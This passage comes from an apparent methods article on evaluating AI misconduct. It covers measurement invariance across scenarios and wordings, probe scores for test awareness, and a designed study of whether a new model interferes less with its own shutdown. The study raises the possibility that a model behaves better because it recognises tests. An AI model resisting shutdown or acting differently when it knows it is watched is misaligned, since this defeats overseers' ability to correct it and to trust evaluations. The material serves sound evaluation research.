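| Partial invariance, trusting 1 to 3 | Those three are sound | 0.1 |
| Partial invariance, trusting 4 and 5 | Those two are sound | 1.35 |
| Alignment method | Most are sound | about 0.1 |
| Approximate Bayesian invariance | All differ slightly, around zero | 0.6 |

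These estimates imply that the odds of misconduct rise by a factor of between 1.1 and 3.9. The Bayesian estimate should not be used here because the scenarios lie between 0.4 and 0.9 from their average, which contradicts its assumption. To use any of the other methods, the researcher has to defend its assumption with knowledge of the scenarios.

Another option is to treat the differences between scenarios as uncertainty about the average rise. If the five scenarios are a random sample of the scenarios that matter, the 95% interval for that average is about −0.3 to 1.5. The evaluator can narrow it only by adding scenarios, not by running the same five more times.

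### Reporting results for each condition

Evaluators can also leave θ out and publish the rate in every condition. To use a range such as "between 4% and 31% across 12 wordings", readers need only assume that the conditions tested resemble those that matter to them. Evaluators should report the individual rates alongside the range, because the range can only widen as more conditions are tried, and a single bizarre wording can set its upper limit.

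Whether an average over conditions is useful depends on where the variation comes from. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied a score for how strongly a model registers that it is being tested. The score is the difference between the model's average internal activity on prompts that announce an evaluation and its average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Differences between models explained only a small share of the variation in these scores. Most of the rest came from interactions between model and prompt, so different prompts ranked the models differently.

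Testing with more wordings reduces this kind of error. Suppose a model's score under any one wording is typically 10 points away from its average over all wordings. Averaging over 16 wordings reduces that error to 2.5 points, while adding a thousand scenarios in the same wording leaves it at 10.

A result that holds in every condition supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often than the old one in every scenario, with every wording and every scaffold. If at least one of those combinations works the same way for both models, and a stronger disposition always produces more misconduct, the new model must have the weaker disposition. The evaluator does not need to know which combination it is. Assuming that one such combination exists is much milder than what the alignment method assumes, but the assumption would still fail if the new model recognised every scenario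 as a test.

### A study of one shutdown test

Suppose a developer announces that its new model is less inclined than the old one to interfere with its own shutdown. The following study would test that claim.

Evaluators give both models 12 scenarios under two scaffolds and four wordings, with 50 runs of each combination, for a total of 9,600 runs. Because the conditions are fully crossed, they can tell whether the difference between the models depends on the scaffold or the wording. Each scenario also has an otherwise identical version without a threat of shutdown, which doubles the number of runs and lets them measure the effect of the threat within each model.

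In six scenarios, the agent has to do something to prevent the shutdown. The other six are reversed, so the agent prevents it by failing to do something. Four scenarios, two of each kind, are candidate anchors. The evaluators write these four after the new model's training has ended, keep them private, and limit them to tools that both scaffolds provide. They name the anchors before seeing any results and later repeat the analysis with different anchors.

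Evaluators run two checks before the main comparison. In the first, system prompts urge the models to keep running, and both models' scores should rise as the prompts become more forceful. In the second, people label transcripts from every condition without knowing which model produced them, and the evaluators calculate how much misconduct the scorer missed in each condition. If a model misbehaves too rarely to supply enough examples, the evaluators can write misconduct into some of its transcripts.

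The scorer records whether the agent interfered and, on a five-step scale, how far it went. *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that equal loadings and thresholds are enough for comparing average levels of a latent variable when items have several ordered outcomes, but not when they have only two.

The evaluators also fix a margin in advance. They might ignore any difference between scenarios that changes the odds by less than a factor of two (0.69 in log-odds). At misconduct rates of about 20%, the 90% interval for a scenario's change relative to the anchors would be about ±0.33, narrow enough to establish equivalence. At rates of 2%, it would be about ±0.93, too wide to establish equivalence whatever the results. The analysis compares each scenario with itself across the two models, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in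 psychology* recommends for reused items. For conclusions about shutdown scenarios in general, the sample size is the number of scenarios, 12, rather than 9,600.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Misconduct falls by a similar amount in all 12 scenarios and every condition, but not in the twins | The disposition is probably weaker, unless test recognition has increased |
| It falls where interference takes action and rises where it takes inaction | The new model acts less readily, and may care about shutdown as much as before |
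| It falls in the other scenarios but not in the anchors | Behaviour improved in those scenarios, perhaps through training on similar ones |
| It falls just as much in the twins without a shutdown | The new model misbehaves less in general, with no change specific to shutdown |
| It falls under only one scaffold | The claim holds for that scaffold alone |
| The scorer misses more of one model's misconduct | None until people have rescored the transcripts |
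| The new model never interferes, even when strongly urged to keep running | Its rate in these conditions is below about 0.1%, but its θ is unknown |
| The change is within the margin in every scenario | The models do not differ meaningfully in these conditions |
| The intervals include both zero and changes beyond the margin | None without more runs |

The result in the first row would support the developer's claim best, but it could also occur if the new model recognized all 12 scenarios as tests. To check, the evaluators could gradually add evidence that the situation is real, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its replay of the July 2026 incident. If the model interfered more often as the evidence accumulated, its low rate would be at least partly due to recognition. If the rate stayed low, a weaker disposition to interfere would become the more likely explanation, provided the evidence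 had convinced the model.
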